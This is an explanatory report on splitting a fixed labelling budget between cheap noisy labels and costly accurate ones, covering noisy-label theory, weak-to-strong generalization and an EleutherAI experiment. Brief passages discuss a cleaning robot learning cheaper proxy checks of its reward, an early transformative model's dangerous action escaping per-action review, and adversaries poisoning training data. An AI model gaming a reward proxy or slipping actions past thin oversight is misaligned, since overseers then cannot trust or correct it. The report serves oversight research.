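# Label quantity versus label quality when eliciting AI capabilities on a fixed human budget

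## What a labelling budget buys

A label is a judgement attached to an example, such as "correct" or "A is better than B", that developers use to train an AI model. Careful labels cost far more than careless ones, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap, error-prone labels, a few careful ones, or a mix. The best choice depends partly on what the model already knows. Large language models learn a great deal during pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which they predict text, and labels often serve mainly to bring out that knowledge.

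Suppose a company wants to find out whether its model can tell secure code from code with a security flaw. The model may well have the knowledge, because it has read a huge number of programs and a good deal of writing about bugs. Asking it outright doesn't settle the question, since pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and a plausible verdict can still be wrong. The company can instead pay someone to judge whether pieces of code are secure, then train the model on those verdicts. Mallen and Belrose (2024) use this example in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* and point out that good verdicts would be extremely expensive, especially for AI-written software whose flaws don't resemble the known ones.

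Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing one reported flaw takes hours to days. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the steps as reproducing the problem, reassessing its severity, checking whether a fix already exists, and writing a detailed report to the software's maintainers. A bare label requires only the first step, but reproducing the problem still takes real work.

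A much cheaper way to label vulnerable code is to use the records programmers keep when they repair security flaws. A researcher can go through years of these records and mark as vulnerable every function (a self-contained block of a program) that a repair changed. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, note that such a label can cost little more than extracting the record. These labels are often wrong, because a repair may also change tests and other code unrelated to the flaw. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, had AI agents check all 35,849 functions marked vulnerable in three widely used datasets. The agents tried to trigger each supposed flaw in the original program, then ran the same test on the repaired one. They confirmed 57.2% of the labels and overturned 19.0%. Nearly all the rest stayed undecided, because failing to trigger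 a flaw doesn't prove that there is none. If the agents' decisions are right, between 57% and 81% of the original labels were correct.

A weak label is a cheap one with a substantial error rate. It may come from a hurried or unskilled person, a small model or, as in these datasets, a rule of thumb. A high-quality label is a costly one that its users treat as correct. In experiments it is usually the benchmark's own answer, the "ground truth". Even laborious checking leaves some doubt. Two reviewers who examined a sample of Zhang and Chen's cases without seeing the agents' decisions backed 90% to 92% of the confirmations.

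### Bringing knowledge out

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained model further on labelled examples. The model assigns a probability to "vulnerable" for each piece of code, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to move that probability towards the label. In few-shot prompting, the developer puts a few worked examples, each with its code and verdict, before the new question. These examples change the model's answer without changing its weights.

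Elicitation means getting a model to show knowledge or skill it already has, rather than teaching it something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between training that makes already accessible behaviours more likely and training that extends the set of behaviours the model can reach. Fine-tuning can do either. Good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviours it would not have produced by itself, so using SFT doesn't by itself show that elicitation happened.

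Mallen and Belrose argue that fine-tuning in their experiments elicited knowledge the models already had. Fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred question-and-answer pairs often made the models answer new questions, on unrelated content, with nontrivial accuracy. So few pairs could hardly have supplied the facts behind those answers, which the models most likely learned in pretraining. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define capability similarly. They count a system as capable of a task if it does well after at most a moderate intervention, such as a few-shot prompt or some fine-tuning on a limited set of good examples.

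That distinction is blurry (nobody has put a number on "moderate"), but it affects how to spend the budget. Wrong labels do direct damage if the model has to learn the facts of code security from them, but some mistakes may do little harm if the labels only have to show it which question to answer.

### The budget as an equation

Write n_w for the number of weak labels and n_h for the number of high-quality ones, and c_w and c_h for the price of one of each. The labelling budget B is then

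B = c_w·n_w + c_h·n_h

In their main example, Mallen and Belrose set the cost of a high-quality label, c_h, at one dollar and the cost of a weak label, c_w, at ten cents. The dollar is a notional unit tied to the price of one high-quality label, which in the problems they have in mind is orders of magnitude more than a real dollar. Buying one high-quality label means giving up c_h/c_w = 10 weak ones, so a budget of 100 dollars buys 100 high-quality labels, 1,000 weak ones, or 50 high-quality and 500 weak. If weak labels are right 75% of the time, the batch of 1,000 contains about 250 mistakes and the batch of 500 about 125.

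It makes sense to spend each additional dollar on whichever kind of label improves the model most. The best choice changes as labels accumulate, because the thousandth weak label usually adds less than the tenth. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, weak labels alone worked best on a small budget, a mixture worked best on a medium budget, and high-quality labels alone worked best on a large budget.

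Labels for checking cost money too. Developers hold some back during training to see when the model has stopped improving, and Mallen and Belrose count these against the budget. A developer who spends everything on weak labels also has no reliable labels to test the finished model.

### Too hard to judge, or too expensive

The budget question belongs to scalable oversight, a wider field that covers methods for judging or training AI where good human judgement is unreliable or too expensive. Bowman and colleagues define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills, which suggests judgements that no unaided person could make. In the earlier *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) start instead from a limited oversight budget. They imagine a cleaning robot whose real reward comes from a detailed human evaluation. The robot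 could learn that asking "is the room clean?" gives a useful approximation, and later that checking for visible dirt gives one with even less effort. They propose combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent use of an imperfect proxy, which is in effect a mixed label budget.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that cost is the more central problem. He considers AIs that take a great many actions, any one of which people could understand given enough time, but they don't have that much time for each. Developers then have to set a per-action oversight budget, the amount of human labour spent on each action, which determines how subtle a problem the overseers will catch.

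Shlegeris grants that for arbitrarily subtle actions there is no real distinction between being unable to afford a check and being unable to check at all, because some actions would take more than an AI project's entire budget to check. But he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape notice if the project spent its whole budget examining it, but very plausible that it would escape notice at the amount a project would spend per action in practice.

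By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six (Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard, 2026). The firms confirmed 94.2% of those, though the rate may not hold for the rest because Anthropic gives priority to the more serious findings. Experts can evidently judge such findings, but Anthropic says human review limits the pace. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue more generally that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output passes beyond expert understanding.

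Some bad judgements are not caused by haste. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) class mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable. They class the difficulty people have with hard tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on these tasks even with perfect information and extended time. Paying the same people to spend more hours on such a task may never turn a weak label into a high-quality one, in which case the budget equation has no value for c_h.

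Where time does help, the time available for each label depends on how many labels training requires. Take 500 hours of expert review. If the model needs 10,000 labels, each gets three minutes. If it needs 100, each gets five hours, which is within the range that Stenberg gives for a real assessment. Shlegeris therefore wants to know how sample-efficient very powerful models will be (how much they will learn from each label). He suggests that if reinforcement learning (training by reward) becomes more sample-efficient as models grow, the best strategy for early transformative models might be to buy many fewer and much more expensive labels than developers use now. He asked for careful research on this possibility. Three months later, Mallen and Belrose published a study of the question for yes-or-no classification, which leaves his conjecture about reinforcement learning open.

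Shlegeris also separates throughput from latency, which the budget equation leaves out. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't yield enough labels of the required quality; latency is too high when the labels arrive too late. Spending more raises throughput more readily than it reduces latency. If an expert takes two days to reach a verdict on a piece of code, hiring a second expert doubles the number of verdicts per week, but each still takes two days. An AI agent may sit idle while it waits for approval of a risky action. Online training, in which developers keep updating a model on judgements of its latest outputs, also works worse when those judgements are late.

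### Better labels and better generalization

A developer who can't afford enough good labels can try to get better labels for the same money, or try to get more out of poor ones. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) describes these as separate approaches to the same problem. The first strengthens the overseer, for instance by letting a human rater ask the model to criticise its own answers before choosing between them. The second changes the training instead, so that the model generalizes correctly from imperfect labels; a simple change to the training objective might be enough.

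In the equation, helping the overseer lowers the price of a label of given accuracy, while changing the training makes each weak label more useful at the same price. A developer can do both, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose combinations. In one, the rater sees the model's criticisms, picks the better answer and says how confident they are. The developer then trains only on the comparisons where the rater was confident.

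Radhakrishnan and colleagues reserve "scalable oversight" for methods that strengthen the overseer, while Mallen and Belrose use the term for both approaches. The broader usage suits questions about money, since both kinds of method are ways to get a better model from the same budget.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike warns that relying on generalization for tasks that nobody can evaluate means taking a "leap of faith". A developer may have plenty of evidence from other tasks and still have little way of checking these. Leike says he is no fan of that leap, but he sees other uses for weak-to-strong generalization, such as reducing the number of labels that a well-supervised process needs.

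### A small model in place of a fallible person

To study how models learn from flawed supervision, researchers need a supervisor who makes mistakes and an answer key that exposes them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, working at OpenAI, let a small model play the part of the fallible human. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth, then have it label examples that it has not seen. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
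2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune the same large model, from its original state, on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do when the labels are all good.

Weak-to-strong generalization has occurred if the large model in step 2 becomes more accurate than the small model that supervised it. Burns and colleagues measure its extent by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

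PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Say the small model gets 60% of test questions right, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the large model trained on ground truth 90%. The gap between the small model and the large model trained on ground truth is 30 points, and training on the weak labels closes 15 of them, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as ground truth. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4.

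Readers need the raw accuracies to interpret the ratio. A supervisor at 85%, a student at 87.5% and a ceiling of 90% also give a PGR of 0.5, though the student has gained only 2.5 points over the supervisor. A one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would shift PGR by 0.2 here, compared with 0.03 in the earlier example.

The set-up is fast, works for any task with an answer key, and needs no human labellers. Mallen and Belrose also use it, with a small model producing the weak labels. They don't count the small model's training on ground truth towards the budget, which is reasonable if that training represents the skill a human labeller already has.

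Burns and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a small model is a good stand-in for a human supervisor. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, so they may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than today's large models imitate a small model's. Pretraining data contains much human-level work on the tasks, which may make that knowledge easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge would be. Small models may also make different mistakes from people. One way to find out would be to have third-graders provide the labels, which Burns and colleagues leave to future work.

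## How much a noisy label is worth

Random mistakes are the easiest kind to analyse. Suppose a labeller judges whether pieces of code are vulnerable and gets each one wrong with the same probability, η, whatever the code looks like. These mistakes average out as labels accumulate. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. Sometimes a search misses contraband, or turns up goods that someone else has hidden in an innocent traveller's luggage. The official can still learn from the searches as long as η is below one half, the point at which their results are no better than coin tosses.

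### How random mistakes weaken the signal

Training works, roughly, by favouring the version of a model that disagrees least with the labels. A model with a true error rate of e disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the model is wrong and the label right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the model is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. If both are wrong they agree, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Adding the two cases gives

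disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)·e

With η = 0.2, a perfect model disagrees with 20% of the labels and a model that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. On clean (error-free) labels, the figures would be 0% and 10%. Noise shrinks the gap between the two models from ten percentage points to six, a factor of 1 − 2η. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) emphasises that noise like this doesn't change which model ranks higher. A developer with unlimited noisy labels could therefore still pick out the better model.

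With a limited number of labels, a smaller gap is harder to see. Chance fluctuations in a measured rate shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. Put the other way round, n noisy labels do roughly the work of

n(1 − 2η)²

clean ones. A label that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.36 of a clean label. One that is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.04, so it takes 25 of them to match a single clean label. If weak labels cost a tenth as much as clean ones, the two are equally good value when (1 − 2η)² = 0.1, which means an accuracy of about 66%.

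Angluin and Laird's theorem on sample size contains the same factor. Take a learner who picks, from N candidate rules that include the correct one, the rule that disagrees least with the labels. To get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels. Their customs official wants to be right 80% of the time (ε = 0.2) and to be 98% sure of getting there (δ = 0.02). With 1,000 candidate rules and a fifth of the verdicts wrong, the formula gives about 1,600 searches. With no wrong verdicts it gives 576, which is 36% of that.

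These numbers are sufficient, but the official may need far fewer. If every verdict is right, the official can discard a rule the first time it fails, and a simpler argument, also from Angluin and Laird, shows that 55 searches are enough. When verdicts are noisy, a single failure never proves a rule wrong. So when a perfect rule is available, a clean label may be worth more, relative to a noisy one, than (1 − 2η)² suggests. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable. The formula describes how much information the labels contain, and a real training run may extract less.

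Labellers are often more likely to miss a flaw than to report one that isn't there. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let the two error rates differ and prove that 1 minus their sum replaces 1 − 2η. If labellers miss 30% of the vulnerable code and wrongly flag 10% of the secure code, the factor is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, and each label is again worth about 0.36. The unequal error rates also bias the model. By the paper's formula, the model that best fits these labels classifies code as vulnerable only where the true probability of a flaw is above 67%, instead of 50%. A developer who knows the error rates can undo this bias by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently in training.

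The same quantity also determines how well a model learns from reward when the checker that awards the reward is unreliable. *Rate or Fate?*, a 2026 analysis of reinforcement learning for language models, finds that learning slows as 1 minus the sum of the checker's two error rates falls, and stops when it reaches zero. Below zero, training makes the model worse.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. They used 374 problems and rewarded the model for the unit tests its programs passed. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and with probability p the experimenters inverted every test result for the group. With no noise, the model averaged 0.890 on held-out problems. At p = 0.2 its average was within one percentage point of that, although the confidence interval includes a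 loss of almost three points. Performance dropped substantially only at p = 0.4 and above.

Labels worth 0.36 each can still produce a result this good because a model already close to its ceiling loses little when it gets less information. The experimenters also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could average out over repeated passes, unlike in a fixed dataset, where a wrong label stays wrong on every pass.

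### Three labels on one example, or one label on each of three

A developer with noisy labellers could ask three of them about the same piece of code and take the majority answer. If each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 89.6% of the time: all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority label is worth 0.63 of a clean one by the (1 − 2η)² rule, but it takes three labels to produce, so the value per label is 0.21. The same labels would be worth 0.36 each if they were spread over three different examples.

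| Accuracy of one label | Worth on its own example | Accuracy of a three-way vote | Worth per label in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 97.2% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 89.6% | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 78.4% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 64.8% | 0.03 |

On a fixed budget, taking a majority vote of three labels per example is worse than labeling three times as many examples once each, at every label accuracy above chance. If q is the accuracy of one label, voting strengthens the signal from each example by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. The factor would need to reach √3, about 1.73, to make up for having a third as many examples.

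Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, give this calculation for the related problem of finding the better of two finished classifiers with a fixed number of noisy test labels. They prove that one label per example is best once the budget is large enough. They also checked almost five billion combinations of settings numerically, many with small budgets, and found no meaningful exception. A developer choosing between two trained models should therefore usually label each test example only once too.

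Their proof assumes that label errors don't favour the worse classifier. That could be false if, for example, the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors. The proof also assumes that unlabelled examples cost next to nothing, and it doesn't apply when a developer wants to know a classifier's exact accuracy. For a new task, Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels per example on a small sample at the start, to see where labellers disagree and make sure they are right more often than not.

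For training, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, prove a similar result about a method of their own, which needs a record of who gave each label. The method trains a model on the raw labels and compares each worker's answers with the model's predictions. It then trains again, giving less weight to the workers who often disagreed. With N labels in total and r labels on each example, the theorem says that the model's error exceeds that of the best available model by at most

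C·√r / (1 − 2β) × (√(V/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/N))

Here V measures how flexible the model is, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C is a constant. β reflects the remaining doubt about the right answer after combining the r labels. Extra labels on the same example reduce β but increase √r. Khetan and colleagues calculate that one label per example gives the lowest bound if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

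The theorem applies only to yes-or-no tasks in which both answers are equally common. Workers' mistakes may depend on the true answer but on nothing else about the example, and each worker must label many examples. The best available model must be wrong at most a quarter of the time. The 82.5% figure also requires all workers to be equally good and unlabelled examples to be free.

The theorem also doesn't show that repetition wins below 82.5%, because it compares upper limits on the error, and the limit for single labels is pessimistic. For workers with error rate η, that limit grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², whereas the limit that Natarajan and colleagues prove for their own method grows only as 1/(1 − 2η). In experiments, Khetan and colleagues found single labels best at much lower accuracies. They simulated workers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a fifth of the workers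 always right and the rest guessing. For a fixed number of labels, their method did best with one label per image. It also did best with single labels when they used 35,000 real labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

A more standard method, which judges workers by comparing them with each other, did better on CIFAR-10 as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. With only one label per image, it cannot tell good workers from bad ones. Repeated labels can therefore be worth paying for when many workers are unreliable and the developer has no other way to identify them.

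Repeated labelling can also be worthwhile when examples are expensive. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) count the cost of preparing an example separately from the cost of labelling it in *Get Another Label?*. At 80% accuracy, the figures above imply that a three-way vote becomes the better buy once an example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. Code is plentiful, but getting an old program to run so that someone can test a supposed flaw may well cost more than that. If examples are scarce and the developer has labelled them all, the only way to buy more weak labels is to have the same examples labelled again.

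Sheng and colleagues also found that when labels are noisy, relabelling the same examples can work better than labelling new ones even if new examples are free, which the (1 − 2η)² rule doesn't predict. They flipped labels at random in twelve datasets and trained decision trees, which sort examples into ever smaller groups and give each group one answer. The discrepancy probably comes from using decision trees, since a few wrong labels can decide the answer for a small group. At the extreme, a single wrong label can cause a learner to fail if it accepts only rules consistent with every label. Dorner and Hardt note that for fine-tuned language models, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) instead found that labelling more examples worked better than repeating labels.

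### Mistakes that more labels don't remove

Real labellers find some examples harder than others. Diochnos describes a model called Massart noise, in which the chance of a wrong label varies from example to example but always stays below one half, so a large enough collection of labels still favours the right answer everywhere. But if labellers are wrong more often than right about some recognisable kind of example, a model can learn the mistake as though it were part of the task. More labels of the same kind reinforce this systematic error.

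The cheap datasets of vulnerable code probably contain a good deal of systematic label error. Their labels also mark tests that programmers changed during a repair as vulnerable, so a model trained on them could learn to call test code vulnerable. Ten times as many repair records would reinforce this error.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether labels are wrong at random or wrong systematically. Suppose one batch of labels is wrong on a random fifth of the examples, and another is wrong on every example of a type that makes up a fifth of the data. Both are 80% accurate. Enough labels of the first kind can train an excellent model, while a model that learns the second kind perfectly gets a fifth of its answers wrong. Taking a majority vote among several labelers doesn't fix the second kind. As Dorner and Hardt point out, if all the labelers are right about the same examples and wrong about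 the rest, the majority is no more accurate than one labeler.

Even deliberate mislabeling does limited harm if the adversary can't choose which labels it has the chance to flip. Diochnos considers an adversary who is given a random fraction of the labels, below one half, and decides which of those to flip. The learner needs no more labels than if the same fraction were flipped by chance. An adversary who can also replace the examples is far more dangerous. Kearns and Li proved, and Diochnos proves again in a simpler setting, that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if such an adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the data, which is only 4.8% for a target error of 5%.

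The proof uses a type of example that makes up 5% of the honest data. The adversary makes every replacement an example of that type with the wrong label, until right and wrong labels for it are equally common and the learner can't determine which is correct. A misconception shared by ordinary labellers concentrates their errors in the same way, even though they don't intend to sabotage the data.

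Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted which tests a program would pass. Its errors were presumably systematic, as model judges' errors tend to be. The trained model's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. There was only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in how often they were wrong as well as in what they got wrong, so the drop can't be attributed to systematic error alone.

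### When high-quality labels overtake weak ones

Here is a simple model of how the two kinds of error affect a budget. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Say that training on n high-quality labels leaves an error rate of 10/n, and training on n weak labels leaves

b + 10/(0.36n)

The first term, b, is the systematic part, which doesn't depend on n. The second is the random part, with each label worth 0.36 of a clean one. If labellers consistently misjudge a type of code that makes up 5% of the examples, b is 0.05. Weak labels cost a tenth as much as high-quality ones, so a budget that buys B high-quality labels would buy 10B weak ones. The error rate is then 10/B with high-quality labels alone and 0.05 + 2.8/B with weak labels alone.

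| Budget, in high-quality labels | Error with high-quality labels only | Error with weak labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| 144 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 300 | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 5.3% |

Weak labels are better up to a budget of about 144. Above that, high-quality labels are better, because error with weak labels can't fall below 5% and adding more of them helps little.

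The crossover depends heavily on the systematic error, b. Halving b to 2.5% doubles the crossover to about 289, and if b were zero, weak labels would be better at every budget. The price of weak labels matters less. Even if they were free, the crossover would rise only to 200, the budget at which high-quality labels alone reach an error of 5%. If random errors made each weak label worth less than a tenth of a high-quality one, weak labels would be worse at every budget.

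Near the crossover, a developer may do better by buying both kinds of label. Weak labels can teach most of the task cheaply. The remaining error is largely one specific mistake, and correcting it may take far fewer high-quality labels than learning the whole task would. Suppose it takes a tenth as many, so that n_h high-quality labels reduce the systematic part of the error from 5% to 1/n_h. With a budget of 144, the developer could buy 900 weak labels and 54 high-quality ones. The random part of the error would be 3.1% and the systematic part 1.9%, for a total of 4.9% after rounding, compared with 6.9% for either kind alone.

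The advantage depends on the correction being easy. In this model, at a budget of 144, the mixture stops being worthwhile if the correction needs more than about 22% of the high-quality labels that the whole task needs. The mixture also doesn't help at very small budgets, because the first 20 high-quality labels don't bring the systematic part below 5%. At a budget of 1,000, the gain is only about 0.3 points. The model probably overestimates the gain at large budgets, since it assumes that enough high-quality labels can completely remove the weak labels' mistakes.

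If the developer chose the examples at random, only about three of the 54 high-quality labels would be for the type of code that the weak labellers misjudge. Three examples could hardly teach a model to recognise an unfamiliar flaw, but they might be enough if the model learned about the flaw in pretraining and only needs to learn that it counts as a flaw here.

They would also have to outweigh the weak labels, which include about 45 examples of the same type, some 36 of them labelled wrongly. If the developer shuffles everything together, the wrong labels for this type far outnumber the correct ones. If the developer instead trains on the weak labels first and the high-quality ones afterwards, the model's last updates come from the reliable labels.

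*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) compared two training orders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The training data contained 145,000 examples with one label each and 500 examples with ten labels each. A model trained on all of them shuffled together matched the majority view of 100 people on 58.4% of test questions. Training on the single-label examples first and the ten-label examples afterwards raised this to 64.6%. Part of the gain may have arisen because the ten-label examples came from the same collection as the test questions and the single-label ones did not. With only 1,000 single-label examples, so that the 500 ten-label ones were no longer heavily outnumbered, the order made almost no difference (53.2% shuffled and 53.1% in sequence).

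## An experiment on how to split the budget

In the invented example above, the best split depended on quantities that a developer seldom knows in advance, such as how much systematic error the weak labels contain. In October 2024, Mallen and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, measured the best split directly. They trained a language model on many combinations of weak and high-quality labels and compared the accuracy it reached with combinations that cost the same.

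### Two models and two kinds of label

The experiment used seven standard language datasets, most of which Burns and colleagues had used before. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, SciQ contains science questions, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. HellaSwag asks which continuation of a short description is sensible. CosmosQA, QuAIL and SocialIQA test reading comprehension and common sense. Mallen and Belrose converted every task to yes-or-no form, so a multiple-choice question became a question of whether one proposed answer is right. Each test set was split evenly between yes and no, so guessing scores 50%.

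The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. For each task, Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples with ground-truth labels. The fine-tuned model then labelled those 8,000 examples and up to 50,500 new ones.

They wanted to elicit knowledge from Llama-3 8B, which has about 16 times as many weights. They gave it a new final layer, with random weights, to turn its internal state into a verdict. They then trained it in two stages, a method they call sequential SFT:

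1. Fine-tune the model on weak labels.
2. Fine-tune the resulting model on high-quality labels for a different set of examples.

A plan with only one kind of label skips the other stage. Each stage reserves some of its labels for validation. Training stops after four validation checks in a row without a clear improvement, and the developer keeps the best version. The validation labels count towards the budget, so $64 buys fewer than 64 high-quality training examples.

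In the main results, a high-quality label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. Mallen and Belrose also worked out the best plan if weak labels cost $0.01 or $0.50.

### Which split won at each budget

Averaged over five tasks (all but BoolQ and CoLA), the best plan for budgets up to $64 was to buy only weak labels. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. A developer with so little money can't buy enough labels of either kind to finish training the model, and weak labels are right often enough that ten more of them help more than one good label for the same money.

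For budgets between $256 and $512, the best plan was to buy many weak labels and some high-quality ones. In this mixed regime, the developer can afford enough weak labels to bring the model close to convergence, where more labels of the same kind hardly change it. Any further money is then better spent on high-quality labels, but the budget is still too small to train the model on those alone.

In the quality-dominant regime, with budgets of $1,024 or more, the best plan was to buy only high-quality labels, since the budget covered enough of them to bring the model close to convergence. Mallen and Belrose regard this regime as the usual situation in machine learning today.

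They give exact figures for an average of three tasks, HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA. The last column below converts their percentages into numbers of labels, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Accuracy of the best plan | Share of labels that were weak | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 170 weak |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 1,220 weak, 135 high-quality |
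| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 420 weak, 980 high-quality |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,097 high-quality |

The accuracies vary by one to three percentage points (one standard deviation) between runs with different random seeds.

The shares are fractions of the number of labels, not of the budget. With a budget of $257, 90% of the labels are weak, but the high-quality ones use slightly more than half the money. With $1,025, 30% of the labels are weak, and they cost $42, or 4% of the budget.

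That helps to explain why the five-task average puts $1,024 in the quality-dominant regime, where weak labels should get nothing, while the best mixture in the three-task average still has 30% weak labels at practically the same budget. Mallen and Belrose plot the five-task results by share of spending, and on that scale a plan that spends 4% on weak labels lies almost at the all-high-quality end. On the three tasks, high-quality labels alone scored 80%, two points less than the best mixture, a gap no larger than the variation between seeds. The five-task average adds SciQ and QuAIL, which could easily reverse such a small difference.

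The mixture gained more at $257. Mallen and Belrose don't list the scores for a single kind of label at this budget, but their results at other prices give upper limits. When weak labels cost 50 cents, the best plan for $257 scored 63%. Buying only high-quality labels was one of the available plans, so it scored at most 63%. When weak labels cost one cent, $65 would buy 6,500 of them, and the best plan for that budget scored 74%. The 2,570 weak labels that $257 buys at ten cents each therefore scored at most 74%. The mixture scored 77%, at least three points more than weak labels alone and at least 14 points more than high-quality labels alone.

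A developer with about this much money could therefore lose far more by insisting on high-quality labels than by settling for weak ones. With $1,025, high-quality labels did better. They scored 80% on their own, while weak labels alone couldn't pass 77%, even if the developer could afford 25,000 of them.

These comparisons slightly overstate how well the winning splits perform. For each budget, Mallen and Belrose report the split with the highest average accuracy on the test questions, and some of those splits will have come out on top partly by chance. A developer would also have to choose the split without seeing those results.

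### Other ways to use the same labels

Mallen and Belrose tried three additions to sequential SFT. In the first, every example comes with a short prompt containing two other examples and their weak labels. They suggest that this makes the task more salient to the model, leaving less for it to learn from fine-tuning.

The second addition is uncertainty sampling. After the weak stage, the developer buys high-quality labels for examples to which the model assigns a probability close to 50%.

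The third is a confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It adds a term to the training objective during the weak stage that rewards the model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak label. This is meant to help the model keep its own answers where they are better than its supervisor's.

| Budget | Sequential SFT | With two-example prompt | With uncertainty sampling | With confidence loss |
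|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 60% | 59% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% |

The two-example prompt was the most useful addition. It raised accuracy by five points at $65 and never lowered it, though at $17 its results varied by seven points between seeds. In a separate comparison of prompts with two, eight or 32 examples, Mallen and Belrose found that the quality of the labels in the prompt made little difference, and the number of examples usually made little difference too. The quality of the labels used for fine-tuning, however, mattered a great deal.

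The two-example prompt also weakens the case for mixing. With it, the best mixture scored 77%, compared with up to 75% for weak labels alone and 73% for 257 high-quality labels alone, which had a standard deviation of ten points. At $1,025, the mixture scored 84% and high-quality labels alone scored 83%. These gaps are all small compared with the variation between runs. On these three tasks, mixing has a clear advantage only with plain sequential SFT, and a developer who uses the prompt may lose little by buying only one kind of label.

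Uncertainty sampling gained two points at $257, where the developer can afford only about 135 high-quality labels and so has the most reason to choose them well. It made no difference at other budgets. A practical drawback is that the expensive labelling can't begin until the first stage of training has finished. Mallen and Belrose think uncertainty sampling might combine well with the two-example prompt, but they didn't test this.

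The confidence loss didn't help at any of these budgets. In an earlier study with the same pair of models, *Experiments in weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), EleutherAI's interpretability team tried several changes to training on weak labels across 21 datasets. Only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent improvement. Any such benefit seems too small to affect how a developer should spend the budget.

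Mallen and Belrose also tested few-shot prompting without fine-tuning. With weak labels at ten cents each, it scored 58% on a $5 budget. They report no sequential SFT result for that budget and label price. Larger budgets didn't improve the prompting score. They expect prompting alone to work less well on tasks that look less like the model's pretraining text.

Together, these results give a Pareto frontier, the set of plans that no other plan beats on both cost and accuracy. Few-shot prompting is on the frontier at the very lowest budgets, and uncertainty sampling is on it at the lower end of the mixed regime. The two-example prompt with sequential SFT makes up most of the rest of the frontier.

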